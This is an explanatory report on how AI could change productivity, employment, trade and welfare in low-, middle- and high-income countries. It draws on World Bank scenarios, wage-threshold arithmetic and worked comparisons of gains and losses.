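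Most economists who have made such estimates expect more than Acemoglu does. Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026), in *Global Monthly*, put the median estimate for the United States at 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with estimates ranging from less than 0.1 to about 1. For comparison, they credit electricity with about 0.9 points a year in Europe, once it was in wide use, and information technology with about 0.5 in the United States.

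### Projections for richer and poorer countries

The World Bank extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries and found that advanced economies would gain more than twice as much productivity from AI as developing ones. It attributed two-thirds of this difference to lower use in developing countries and one-third to lower exposure. It assumed that exposure and use stay at current levels, so faster adoption in poorer countries would narrow the gap.

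In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9%. After ten years at these higher rates, advanced economies would be 26% larger than without AI, and developing economies 8% larger.

Developing economies would still grow faster, but their growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3. They would keep catching up in total output, but at less than half the speed. Their populations also tend to grow faster, so they would catch up even more slowly in income per person, and some could fall further behind. In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies grow by 1.3% a year, so AI barely changes the gap.

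The optimistic figures, including the 4.9%, are closer to upper limits than to likely outcomes. The Bank says they rest on current rates of AI use, but the analysis it cites for them, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), made the same assumptions about productivity for rich and poor countries. It calls the results upper bounds and the assumption "especially optimistic" for developing economies.

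The timing is also implausible. The Bank presents the rates as averages for the 2020s, although AI's effect in the scenarios starts only in 2026. After growing by 1.2% a year in the first six years of the decade, advanced economies would have to grow by 7.2% a year in the last four to average 3.6%.

### Does low exposure also mean little growth?

Under Development argues that the small number of jobs AI could do in poor countries, which reassures optimists, also limits the gains: "No exposure means no displacement, but it also means no boom." In Hulten's theorem, the share of output affected limits how much the economy can gain, and that share is small in a country with few office workers. The optimistic argument can still hold for health and schooling, but it is hard to expect the same office software to bring both very little disruption and very fast growth.

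Optimists can reply that making a few professionals more capable matters more where professionals are scarce. If a country has one radiologist per million people, software that doubles the number of scans each radiologist can read may help far more patients than it would in Germany. Under Development accepts that this matters for welfare but denies that it makes a country prosperous.

The reply is stronger when a lack of expertise holds up other work. Suppose a repair technician's pay is 1% of a factory's costs, and its machines stand idle one day in five because he is busy elsewhere. By Hulten's theorem, halving the cost of repairs would raise output by 0.5%. But if AI helps the factory's own staff fix the machines at once, the machines run five days instead of four, and output rises by 25%. The theorem leaves out this gain because it weights the technician's work by his pay.

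That large gain disappears if the machines also stop for lack of power. Under Development argues that poor countries usually face several such obstacles at once, so removing one does little and investors have little reason to try. It notes that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still lack electricity, even though it has been useful for 140 years. Managers may also fail to act on good advice. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, free consulting raised productivity by 17%, but only slowly, and most firms never took up the freely available methods on their own. An AI adviser could give similar advice much more cheaply, but the consultants also spent time helping managers put it into practice.

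### Abundant information and abundant intelligence

Most of the AI services in clinics, schools and farms give people information they lacked. Daniel Björkegren, who studied the chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, distinguishes this abundant information from abundant intelligence, meaning AI that can plan, use tools and finish complex work. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (Björkegren, 2026), he argues that many poorer countries are preparing for abundant information while rich ones prepare for abundant intelligence.

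Rich countries have an advantage here because firms are adding AI to the work of people they already employ, which Björkegren calls "grafting". A manager uses AI first for emails and slides, then for larger projects. About 41% of workers in high-income countries do skilled knowledge work, as managers, professionals or technicians, compared with fewer than 10% in low- and middle-income countries. Poorer countries also have fewer digital records, so AI has less data to use. A program can plan a supermarket's deliveries from its sales data, but it can't do this for a market stall whose owner keeps the accounts in her head.

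This leads Björkegren to question the advice that developers should always design AI to assist workers rather than replace them. That advice may suit a country with many office workers to protect. But a shopkeeper in a low-income country has no marketing staff to assist, so she might gain more from AI that could plan and run a whole advertising campaign. Fully automating office work could therefore augment the work of less educated people.

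Under Development replies that AI which needs no human help needs no local workers either, so the profits would go to its foreign owners. That would hurt a country that hoped to sell office work, but the shopkeeper may still benefit. If the campaign brings her $50 in extra profit and costs her $5, she keeps $45 whoever owns the software. If one company controlled the market and charged $45, she would keep only $5. Björkegren therefore wants governments to make sure they have several suppliers.

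He does not expect intelligence to transform every industry. Even millions of data scientists, he writes, would probably do little for small farms, because other things hold farming back. The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser is another reason for caution, because owners of weaker businesses did worse with its advice. An AI that carried out its own advice could spare these owners from having to choose what to do, but it could also lose their money faster.

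### How factories and offices raised incomes

Most growth has come when workers moved from farms to factories and later to offices, where each person produces more, and few countries have become rich through better advice to farmers.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, and a farm worker produces $1,000 worth of goods a year while a factory worker produces $4,000. With 90 on farms and 10 in factories, total output is $130,000. If ten farm workers move to factories, output rises 23% to $160,000, although nobody has become better at either job.

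Foreign customers make such moves possible on a large scale, because people in a poor country can't afford to buy everything new factories produce. According to a second post on Under Development, every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 relied on exports. South Korea's income per person rose from $100 to more than $35,000 within a lifetime as its exports changed from wigs and plywood to ships, cars and semiconductors. Exports also bring in the dollars a country needs to import machines.

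Foreign customers can teach producers too. In an experiment in Egypt, researchers gave export orders to randomly chosen rug workshops. Those workshops earned 16–26% higher profits and learned to make better rugs with the same looms and materials, because foreign buyers demanded higher quality and told them what to improve.

Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard University, believes that most poor countries can no longer rely on factories for growth. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of his reasons, modern factories need more machines and skilled workers than they did in countries that industrialised earlier, and production is spread across many countries, so a new factory creates fewer jobs for people leaving farms. A few countries, such as Viet Nam and Bangladesh, may still grow this way for another generation.

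Manufacturing jobs began to decline long before ChatGPT. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, the decline started when income reached about $35,000 per person in today's dollars, according to *Under Development*. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, it started at about $1,800. Even where manufacturing grows, it now brings fewer jobs. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat, though higher prices may account for some of the rise in exports.

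Exported services looked like an alternative because a call centre needs a good connection but no port. India and the Philippines showed that such work could employ millions. AI now threatens the simplest of these jobs, so Rodrik puts more hope in local services such as shops, restaurants and care for the elderly. These already employ many people and are hard to replace from abroad. But a restaurant in a poor town can't grow much faster than its customers' incomes, and governments know far less about making restaurants productive than about building industrial parks.

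### How AI could narrow both routes

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) explains how technology that makes the world richer can make some countries poorer. Poor countries mostly sell what they have plenty of, such as labour and natural resources. If AI lets rich countries do without some of these exports, the exports fall in price relative to the goods that poor countries import.

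Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model in which skilled workers in rich countries and imported natural resources together produce the world's output. Suppose output is worth $100 and resource exporters receive 30% of it, or $30. If new technology cuts their share to 20%, output has to rise to $150 for them to still receive $30. If it rises only to $120, the world is 20% richer but the exporters receive $24.

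A government can tax people who gain from AI and compensate those who lose within its own country, but no institution does this between countries on any comparable scale. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI could stop or reverse some poor countries' progress towards rich-country living standards, though they stress how uncertain this is. They also think a new strategy that draws on farming and services could partly replace export manufacturing.

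Their case about resources looks weaker now than their case about labour. They expected AI and other digital technology to reduce overall demand for resources, but the data-centre boom has since increased demand for copper, cobalt and other minerals. The extra demand may not help ordinary people in the countries that mine them, because mineral wealth can keep a corrupt government in power without creating many jobs. Rethink Priorities notes that the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and remains among the poorest countries.

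Low wages protect some workers from AI, but perhaps not for long. The clerk in the earlier example earns $200 a month, and her employer had no reason to buy software for $100. Under Development reports that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 10 to 50 each year. If the price dropped to $10, the employer would save $90 a month, or 45% of her wage. She might have to accept less pay to keep her job. Hourly rates for translators on the freelance platform Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT's release.

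The greatest loss for the poorest countries may be jobs that employers never create. Suppose a low-income country hopes for 50,000 call-centre jobs by 2035 and gets 10,000. No count of layoffs would include the missing 40,000. The World Bank finds that between 2012 and 2023, employment in low- and middle-income countries shifted towards the industries most exposed to AI and away from the least exposed. Because jobs were growing in exposed industries, these countries' low exposure today understates what they could lose.

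Hiring has already slowed in the two countries that lead in outsourcing. In the Philippines, the growth rate of outsourcing jobs roughly halved between 2023 and 2025. India's top IT firms hired around 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and 120,000 in 2025, according to Under Development, though part of the fall followed a hiring boom during the pandemic. AI is only one possible reason for the slowdown, but whatever the cause, fewer new contracts are bad for countries that hoped to follow India and the Philippines into the industry.

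Egypt, Jordan and Morocco are among the countries that have tried to become centres for exporting services. The World Bank considers parts of their region especially vulnerable because unemployment is concentrated among educated young people and youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in some countries.

Developing countries would be short of jobs even without AI. About 1.2 billion young people in these countries will reach working age over the next decade, and the Center for Global Development reports that only about 420 million can expect to find a job. Most of the others cannot afford to be idle and will probably farm, trade or do casual work. A country with too few good jobs has more to lose if AI leads one of its few growing industries to stop hiring.

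### Where AI could open up trade

AI is also creating exports. Chips, electronics and other goods used to make or run AI rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value. Making these goods requires factory workers as well as engineers, so it could keep the older route to growth open for some countries.

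However, the five developing countries that export most of these goods are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is low-income. They already had factories, ports and experienced suppliers. A country without these can't easily start with computer chips. Low-income countries also have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity.

AI can fill in customs forms, plan shipments and help small exporters find buyers abroad, which could lower trade costs for more countries. The World Bank cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could increase global trade by 34–37% by 2040. That global figure doesn't show who would sell the additional goods and services. If AI mainly makes machines and highly skilled workers more productive, countries with plenty of both could capture most of the increase.

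The effects also depend on what a country sells now. The World Bank expects small productivity gains and little change in employment in countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, where many people work in farming or manufacturing. It is more hopeful about Ghana and Indonesia, whose export-related jobs include more work that AI can assist without replacing the worker.

Better translation could most help people who have useful skills but don't speak the language of potential employers. Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* suggests that AI could train engineers in poor countries and translate for them in real time, so that they could compete for work abroad. It also raises the possibility that countries with little exposure to AI and poor infrastructure will miss out, and does not say which outcome is more likely.

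A French-speaking bookkeeper in Togo, for instance, could use AI translation to work for a client in Germany. But the client may be able to use the same software to keep the books instead of hiring her. Translation would therefore help her most in work where clients still want a person to check the figures, visit a supplier or take responsibility for a mistake.

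## When the effects arrive in low-, middle- and high-income countries

A client in Germany will keep paying a bookkeeper in Togo only while she costs less than software or does better work. Employers everywhere make the same comparison, and where wages are low, AI takes longer to become cheaper than workers. Automation should therefore start in rich countries and reach poor ones later. People disagree about whether useful AI tools will reach poor countries before automation does.

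### How wages set the date

Rogelberg reported in May 2026 that American call-centre workers earned about $2,866 a month on average, while Filipino ones earned between $243 and $1,948. If AI that can replace one agent costs $1,000 a month, an employer saves about $1,866 a month by replacing an American on the average wage but loses $400 by replacing a Filipino who earns $600. The employer would therefore replace only the American.

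The table shows what happens if the price of AI then halves every year.

| Monthly cost of AI per agent replaced | American on $2,866 | Filipino on $1,948 | Filipino on $600 | Filipino on $243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | Worker is cheaper | Worker is cheaper |
| $500 after one year | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | Worker is cheaper |
| $250 after two years | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | Worker is cheaper |
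| $125 after three years | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper |

The best-paid Filipino agents are at risk as soon as the American is. For the others, the extra time depends on the gap in wages and on how fast the price falls:

delay in years = log(higher wage ÷ lower wage) ÷ log(yearly fall in price).

If the price of AI halves each year, the Filipino earning $600 starts to cost more than AI 2.3 years after the American does. If the price falls tenfold each year, the delay is about eight months. Under Development gives a tenfold yearly fall as the low end of its range for AI of constant ability.

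But some costs fall more slowly. Suppose $700 of the $1,000 pays for computing, and $300 pays for engineers to connect the software and staff to take the calls it can't handle. When computing becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $370. That is less than $600, but even if computing were free, the remaining $300 would be more than the wage of the agent on $243. An employer also pays for an agent's desk, training and supervisor, though, so AI can save money before its price drops to the agent's wage.

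Early signs that AI is displacing workers come mainly from rich countries. Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service jobs and that the remaining 5,000 workers shared the work with AI. A Stanford study of American payrolls up to June 2026, reported by the Straits Times, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly or fell further in occupations exposed to AI than in others, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call this evidence descriptive, and Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States as a whole.

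Job losses can also come much later than forecast, or not at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, predicted a decade ago that radiology would stop needing people. The number of American radiologists has since grown by 10%.

Low-income countries face obstacles to automation besides price. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model judge whether it would be feasible to automate each of 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, with AI or other technology. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements were that a task could feasibly be automated in the United States but not locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Employers often lacked the necessary machinery, digital records or connected systems. These judgements come from a model, but in 11 of 12 countries they predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed scores did.

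Clerical work could be automated even in low-income countries. More than half of the tasks that employers there could automate needed only software that follows fixed rules. A payroll clerk in Chad may therefore lose her job to an ordinary accounting program before AI becomes cheap enough to replace her.

### Whose decision counts

Employers have to be able to afford AI and also adopt it. For people who sell their work abroad, these two conditions apply in different countries.

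| Worker | Wage that AI has to undercut | Country whose firms must adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| American agent serving an American bank | $2,866 | United States |
| Filipino agent serving an American bank | $600 | United States |
| Filipino agent serving a Philippine bank | $600 | Philippines |

Low pay and slow adoption of AI both give some job protection to an agent who serves a Philippine bank, but only low pay gives any to an agent who serves an American bank.

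American restrictions on offshoring could also stop low pay from protecting Filipino agents' jobs. A bank that could not send calls abroad would choose between AI at $1,000 and an American agent at $2,866, and would buy the AI. The Philippines would lose the work even though its agents still cost less than the software.

### Tools first or disruption first?

In the optimistic scenario, useful tools reach poor countries years before automation does, because low wages and paper records slow automation, while even a farmer without a computer can get a text message. Some of these services already operate on a large scale, including India's monsoon messages and Kenya's helpdesk for pregnant women.

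Björkegren adds that poor countries have fewer rules and professional institutions that might block AI. A bill in New York state would restrict chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. Kenya has two doctors per 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so it has more reason to allow medical advice from AI and might do so sooner. But Björkegren warns that patients may have little recourse when the advice is wrong.

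Gmyrek and colleagues think the order could be reversed. The office workers most exposed to automation are mostly online already, so their jobs could disappear before AI reaches the many offline workers it could help. Gmyrek and colleagues are especially concerned about clerical jobs, which gave many women in today's rich countries a way into paid work.

Latin America shows a similar imbalance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that 2–5% of jobs there are at serious risk of automation, while about 17 million jobs that AI could improve belong to people without adequate digital access.

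Lack of access is much less severe outside the poorest countries. In the countries that Gmyrek and colleagues studied, AI could assist people in 441.8 million jobs, and people without internet access hold only 15.1% of those jobs. They think the true share is higher, because many low-income countries lack good data. They also use data on who is online to infer the order in which effects arrive, which they have not observed.

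They also count only how AI helps people in their own jobs. A farmer who receives a forecast by text message, or a patient whose nurse has a connected tablet, can benefit without being online. The two sequences therefore mostly affect different people, and both can happen in one country. A graduate in Bamako might lose an office job in the same year that her mother first gets good advice about her crops.

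Put together, the arguments imply roughly the following order.

| Countries | Job losses | Gains from tools |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | Early, because wages are high and firms adopt AI quickly | Early, but many people can already see an expert |
| Middle-income, selling office work abroad | Early in export work and later in local firms | Early in well-connected cities and later in rural areas |
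| Low-income | Few at first, mostly in offices, along with export jobs that never arrive | Early for advice by phone and late for tools that need a working clinic or school |

### The World Bank's scenarios to 2035

The World Bank's scenarios start from today's exposure to generative AI, about 21% of jobs in developing countries.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Exposed share of jobs in developing countries, 2035 |
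|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | Each year, AI reaches 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed | About 25% |
| Moderate progress and a changing job mix | The same, while the mix of jobs moves towards that of high-income countries | Just above 30% |
| Advanced progress | Each year, AI reaches 10% of the occupations not yet exposed, including routine manual ones | More than 50% |

Compounding makes the difference between the yearly rates clearer. After ten years, the share of today's unexposed occupations that AI has reached is

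1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% with moderate progress, and

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% with advanced progress.

In the moderate scenario, AI reaches 22% of these occupations, but this adds only about four percentage points to the exposed share of jobs. The increase is small because the model adds occupations in order of their current exposure scores, and the next ones to be added employ few people in developing countries. Farmers and labourers come near the end, so the exposed share passes 50% only when AI can do much of their work.

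The Bank considers moderate technical progress the most likely, but it expects the speed of adoption to matter more and models adoption separately. In its baseline scenario, AI use in developing countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, yet the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. These figures would roughly fit a rise from 3% to 30% of people in developing countries and from 27% to 76% in high-income countries.

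These projections start from the share of people who used ChatGPT in 2025, estimated from mobile web traffic. The Bank assumes that adoption will follow a curve like the internet's, reaching 75% in developing countries and 95% in high-income countries by 2055. In a more optimistic scenario, both groups reach 95% by then, and use in developing countries grows nearly twentyfold by 2035. The Bank thinks poorer countries are unlikely to catch up this quickly.

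Counting users in each country is a reasonable way to project who will benefit from a chatbot, but a poor way to project losses through trade, which depend on AI adoption by foreign clients. The scenarios also count a job as exposed whether AI can do a modest part of it or nearly all of it, so the exposed share of jobs would not change if AI went from helping translators to replacing them.

### Remote work in late 2026

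AI has recently made that kind of improvement in freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test of how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

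A success rate of 41.3% can be enough to change what a client does. Suppose it costs a client $60 to have AI attempt a project and to check the result. If the work is good, the client needs nobody else. If it is bad, the client hires a freelancer after all. With a success rate of *p*,

average cost = $60 + (1 − *p*) × freelancer's fee.

| Success rate | Average cost if the freelancer charges $200 | Average cost if the freelancer charges $100 |
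|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $255 | $158 |
| 21% | $218 | $139 |
| 41.3% | $177 | $119 |

If AI succeeds on 2.5% or 21% of projects, the client does better to hire the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, the client does better to try AI before hiring the freelancer who charges $200, who would then lose about four projects in ten. The freelancer who charges $100 would keep the work until the success rate passes 60%. Low pay again delays the loss of work, but the index rose by almost 39 percentage points in just over a year.

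The index consists of freelance projects, not a sample of all remote work, so the results are a stronger warning for freelancers than for call-centre agents.

### Robots in late 2026

The World Bank's advanced scenario depends on AI doing physical work, and robots have improved quickly too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. A humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets from bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and put them into containers in the right order. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked.

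A 4% failure rate can be costly in a factory. If the 96% success rate applied to each bracket and a container held ten, only 66% of containers would be free of errors. For other tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

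General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks to complete with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by directing a controller that engineers had already trained. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that slow reasoning and limited internet speeds delay a robot's movements, which would be a particular problem where connections are poor.

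Robots also need training for each new kind of task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult manual tasks, such as inserting a key, says he badly underestimated the robots. The robots learn a task from people who guide them through it hundreds of times. This training suits a production line, where the task stays the same, better than a hillside farm, where every plot is different.

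The wage threshold delays robots more than office software, because motors and metal do not become ten times cheaper in a year. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts five years and replaces one worker on each of two shifts. Leaving out power and repairs, the robot costs $500 a month for each worker it replaces. A German factory that pays workers $4,000 a month would save $3,500 a month on each job, while a factory that pays $100 would lose $400. If robots became 20% cheaper every year, their monthly cost per worker would take just over seven years to fall to $100.

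Factories in poor countries could still lose export orders before then. If robots make production in Hungary cheap enough, a European carmaker may stop buying parts from a distant country with low wages. The progress in robotics makes the advanced scenario more plausible for factories but gives little reason to expect robots on small farms in low-income countries by 2035.

### What faster progress would change

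Forecasters have begun to expect much faster progress than the Bank's moderate scenario assumes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters saw a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier in the year, none of them had expected AI to replace the best researchers so soon. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast could be wrong if that effect fades. Even if the forecast is right, AI that outperforms experts would still have to become cheaper than a clerk who earns $200 a month before it took over the clerk's job.

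Faster progress in AI shortens the time that low wages protect office jobs, but does much less to speed up the building of power lines and clinics. Suppose a low-income country needs eight years to equip and staff its rural clinics for AI tools, and AI will cost less than its office workers in ten. The clinics benefit two years before the office jobs are at risk. If AI becomes cheaper and more capable twice as fast, the clinics still take eight years, but the office jobs are at risk after five, three years before the clinics are ready.

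Advice by phone would still come first. If a voice service takes one year to set up, it would arrive well before automation at either speed, and faster progress could improve its answers and how well it handles local languages. The optimistic sequence is therefore most likely to hold for tools that need little besides a phone, and least likely for those that depend on electricity, equipment and trained staff.

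If disruption comes first, faster AI progress means that export workers and graduates face losses sooner, and AI may take over jobs that it now only assists. People who are offline gain nothing from better models until they can use them. A deliberate slowdown would help them only if governments used the extra time to extend power and internet access, and it would also delay improvements to the tools that people can already use by phone.

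## Weighing the gains against the losses

To judge whether a country is better off, a fair comparison needs the number of people who gain and lose, how much their lives change and how long the changes last. Knowing which came first is not enough, though a farmer may get useful advice years before a clerk in the same country loses her job. The comparison should count only what AI caused. If a recorded message would have given the farmer the same advice, or an ordinary accounting program would have replaced the clerk, that gain or loss should be left out. The comparison also requires deciding how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a richer one.

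### A worked example

Suppose a country has one million farm households that live on $600 a year each, and an AI adviser raises each household's income by $30 a year. AI also halves the incomes of 10,000 clerks who each earned $3,000 a year. The households gain $30 million a year and the clerks lose $15 million, so the monetary gains are twice the losses.

Adding up dollars treats $30 as equally valuable to everybody. Economists often assume instead that equal percentage changes in income matter equally, so a rise from $600 to $630 does as much good as a rise from $3,000 to $3,150. This is called logarithmic utility, because logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal amounts:

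change in well-being = ln(income after ÷ income before).

Each household gains ln(630 ÷ 600) = 0.0488, and each clerk loses ln(2) = 0.693. In total, the gains are about 48,800 and the losses about 6,900, a ratio of about seven to one. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, uses this logarithmic model of income when it compares grants.

A dollar is worth five times as much to a household on $600 as to a clerk on $3,000. The ratio is lower than the ten to one this might suggest, because each dollar the clerk loses hurts her more than the one before.

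The result can easily change.

| Case | Gains and losses in money | Gains and losses with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| All households use the tool, 10,000 clerks lose half their income | $30 million and $15 million | 48,800 and 6,900 |
| A tenth of households use it, 10,000 clerks lose half | $3 million and $15 million | 4,900 and 6,900 |
| All households use it, 100,000 clerks lose half | $30 million and $150 million | 48,800 and 69,300 |

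In the second and third cases, the losses exceed the gains on both measures. If 10,000 clerks are affected, the gains exceed the losses in money only when more than half of households use the tool, but with logarithmic utility 15% of households is enough. If every household uses it, the losses exceed the gains in money when more than 20,000 clerks are affected, and with logarithmic utility when more than about 70,000 are.

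Someone who gives the poorest even more weight could reach a different conclusion. If a dollar's value were inversely proportional to the square of income, a dollar would count 25 times as much for the household as for the clerk, and the gains would exceed the losses in all three cases. Choosing between these weights is a moral judgement that better data on AI cannot settle.

How long the gains and losses last matters as much as their size. If the clerks find equally good jobs after two years and the farmers benefit for ten, the gains are 35 times the losses, assuming logarithmic utility. But if a donor stops paying for the tool after two years and the clerks' pay stays low for 20 years, the losses are larger than the gains.

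Comparing gains and losses in money and in logarithmic utility can also give opposite results, depending on what would have happened without AI. If recorded messages would have brought the farmers $20 of their $30, AI adds only $10 per household. The gains are then smaller than the losses in money ($10 million against $15 million) but still more than twice as large in logarithmic utility.

The example also counts each household and each clerk once. If a farm household has five members and a clerk's pay supports ten people, counting everyone halves the ratio from seven to three and a half. People's ability to bear a loss also depends on more than their income. According to *Artificial intelligence is transforming middle-class jobs. Can it also help the poor?* (López-Calva, Rodríguez-Castelán and Winkler, 2025), the jobs most open to automation in Latin America are mostly middle-class, but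 women and young people hold a disproportionate share of them. Both groups already have trouble finding good work.

### Adding lives saved

Some of the most valuable things AI might do don't show up in anyone's income. GiveWell (2025), which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, compares health and income by giving each outcome a "moral weight". Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Preventing the death of a five-year-old counts as 134, and preventing that of a forty-year-old counts as 86.

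These weights fit the example neatly, because halving a clerk's income undoes one doubling. If people spend what they earn and each household counts as one person, the 10,000 clerks lose 10,000 units a year. When a tenth of households use the tool, they gain about 7,040 units, which leaves a shortfall of 2,960. A health tool that saved 23 five-year-olds a year would more than make up for it:

2,960 ÷ 134 = 22.1.

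In the case with 100,000 clerks, saving about 220 lives would offset the losses. These are small numbers for a country with millions of people, so even a modest effect on deaths could decide the comparison. But trials of general AI tools in clinics have been far too small to detect such an effect, so any estimate of lives saved here is a guess.

The weights are uncertain too. GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory, and in early 2019 it valued preventing a child's death at only 48, which would raise the 23 lives to 62. It later increased the weight, partly because 1,820 low-income people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya valued preventing deaths, especially of children under five, more highly than GiveWell's staff had. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the survey.

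According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a substantial share of respondents chose to save one more life no matter how many people would otherwise receive cash. Taken literally, these answers would mean that one life outweighs any number of lost jobs. But people may choose differently when the money is real, and GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025.

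Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes measuring income and deaths in years of well-being. This approach could include the distress of losing a job, which a figure for lost income leaves out, and the grief of a family whose child dies.

### When gains and losses fall in different countries

In the example, the government could in principle take $15 from each farm household, give the clerks back everything they had lost, and still leave each household $15 better off. Economists sometimes treat the possibility of such a payment as proof that a change is worthwhile, but it doesn't help the clerks unless someone actually pays them. Taxing families on $600 to restore incomes of $3,000 would also be hard to defend. It would make more sense to tax the businesses that saved money by replacing the clerks.

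If the farmers live in Burkina Faso and the clerks worked for American banks in the Philippines, the totals are the same, but the Philippine government can't tax the farmers or the banks' cost savings in New York. The world as a whole can therefore gain a lot while Filipino workers have no claim on any of the gain.

*Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, suggests international remedies. Governments could work together to close tax loopholes for multinational companies and enforce competition rules, since a small country has little power over a technology giant. They could also let developing countries use patented technology free or cheaply. This would cost inventors little, because most patents earn most of their income in rich countries. The article does not estimate how much money these measures would return to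 the countries that lose work.

Workers can also share in gains abroad by migrating, but how many can do so depends heavily on the destination country's rules. The Center for Global Development reports that Japan's agreements with the Philippines, Indonesia and Viet Nam have brought in only a few thousand nurses and care workers since 2008. Candidates must pass licensing exams in Japanese, and only about 7% of the nurses have done so. Germany relaxed its language and qualification rules in 2023–24 and issued about 200,000 work visas in the following year. A call-centre agent would still need to retrain to work as a nurse.

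### Why losing a job costs more without insurance

A clerk who loses her job may lose far more than half her income. If about 5,560 clerks lose 90% of their pay to AI, instead of 10,000 losing half, the total loss of income is still $15 million. But the loss in utility, assuming logarithmic utility, nearly doubles, from 6,900 to 12,800.

Insurance reduces this harm by spreading it. If one of these clerks now lives on $300 a year, a hundred workers who still earn $3,000 could give up $12 each to pay her a benefit of $1,200. Her well-being would rise by ln(1,500 ÷ 300) = 1.61, while theirs would fall by 0.40 in total. The country would have no more money than before, but the benefit would do four times as much good as the contributions do harm.

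The World Bank reports that three out of four people in low-income countries would receive no social protection benefits if they lost their jobs. These countries spend 1.6% of national output on social protection, compared with 6.4% in upper-middle-income countries. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, 1.6% is $16 per person for all benefits combined. Clerks with formal jobs are more likely to be covered than farmers or traders, so the three-in-four figure may overstate their risk of going without benefits. The relatives and shopkeepers who depend on a clerk's pay are less likely to be covered.

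Part of the problem is how countries pay for insurance. The Center for Global Development points out that when benefits come from charges on formal jobs, employers hire people off the books or not at all. It wants general taxes to pay for benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs. Public-sector unions, formal workers who have already paid in, and the agencies that run the current schemes have reasons to resist this change.

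Several countries have tried parts of such a system, as the World Bank and the Center for Global Development describe.

| Policy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that follow the worker | Chile combines personal savings accounts with a shared fund | Workers keep their benefits when they change jobs |
| Voluntary savings by phone | EjoHeza in Rwanda | It reached 3 million savers in five years |
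| Emergency cash by phone | Novissi in Togo, from April 2020 | It started quickly because mobile money was already widespread |
| Payments that start at a warning sign | A programme for climate shocks in Niger | Consumption, income and well-being improved |
| Cash transfers paid for by taxes | Bolsa Família in Brazil | It reaches informal workers on a large scale |

None of this is evidence about jobs lost to AI. EjoHeza is a long-term savings scheme, so having many savers does not mean they could live on their savings after losing a job. Niger's results are the most encouraging because they measure how people lived, but the loss of a clerk's job, unlike a drought, may be permanent.

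The World Bank suggests a similar warning system for AI, with payments that begin when, for example, unemployment claims jump in one occupation. This would work poorly in a country where hardly anyone can make a claim. That country would need another signal, such as job advertisements or tax records, but those miss most informal work. Digital payments can also exclude people. In several African countries, people in remote places lost access to benefits because they had no network coverage.

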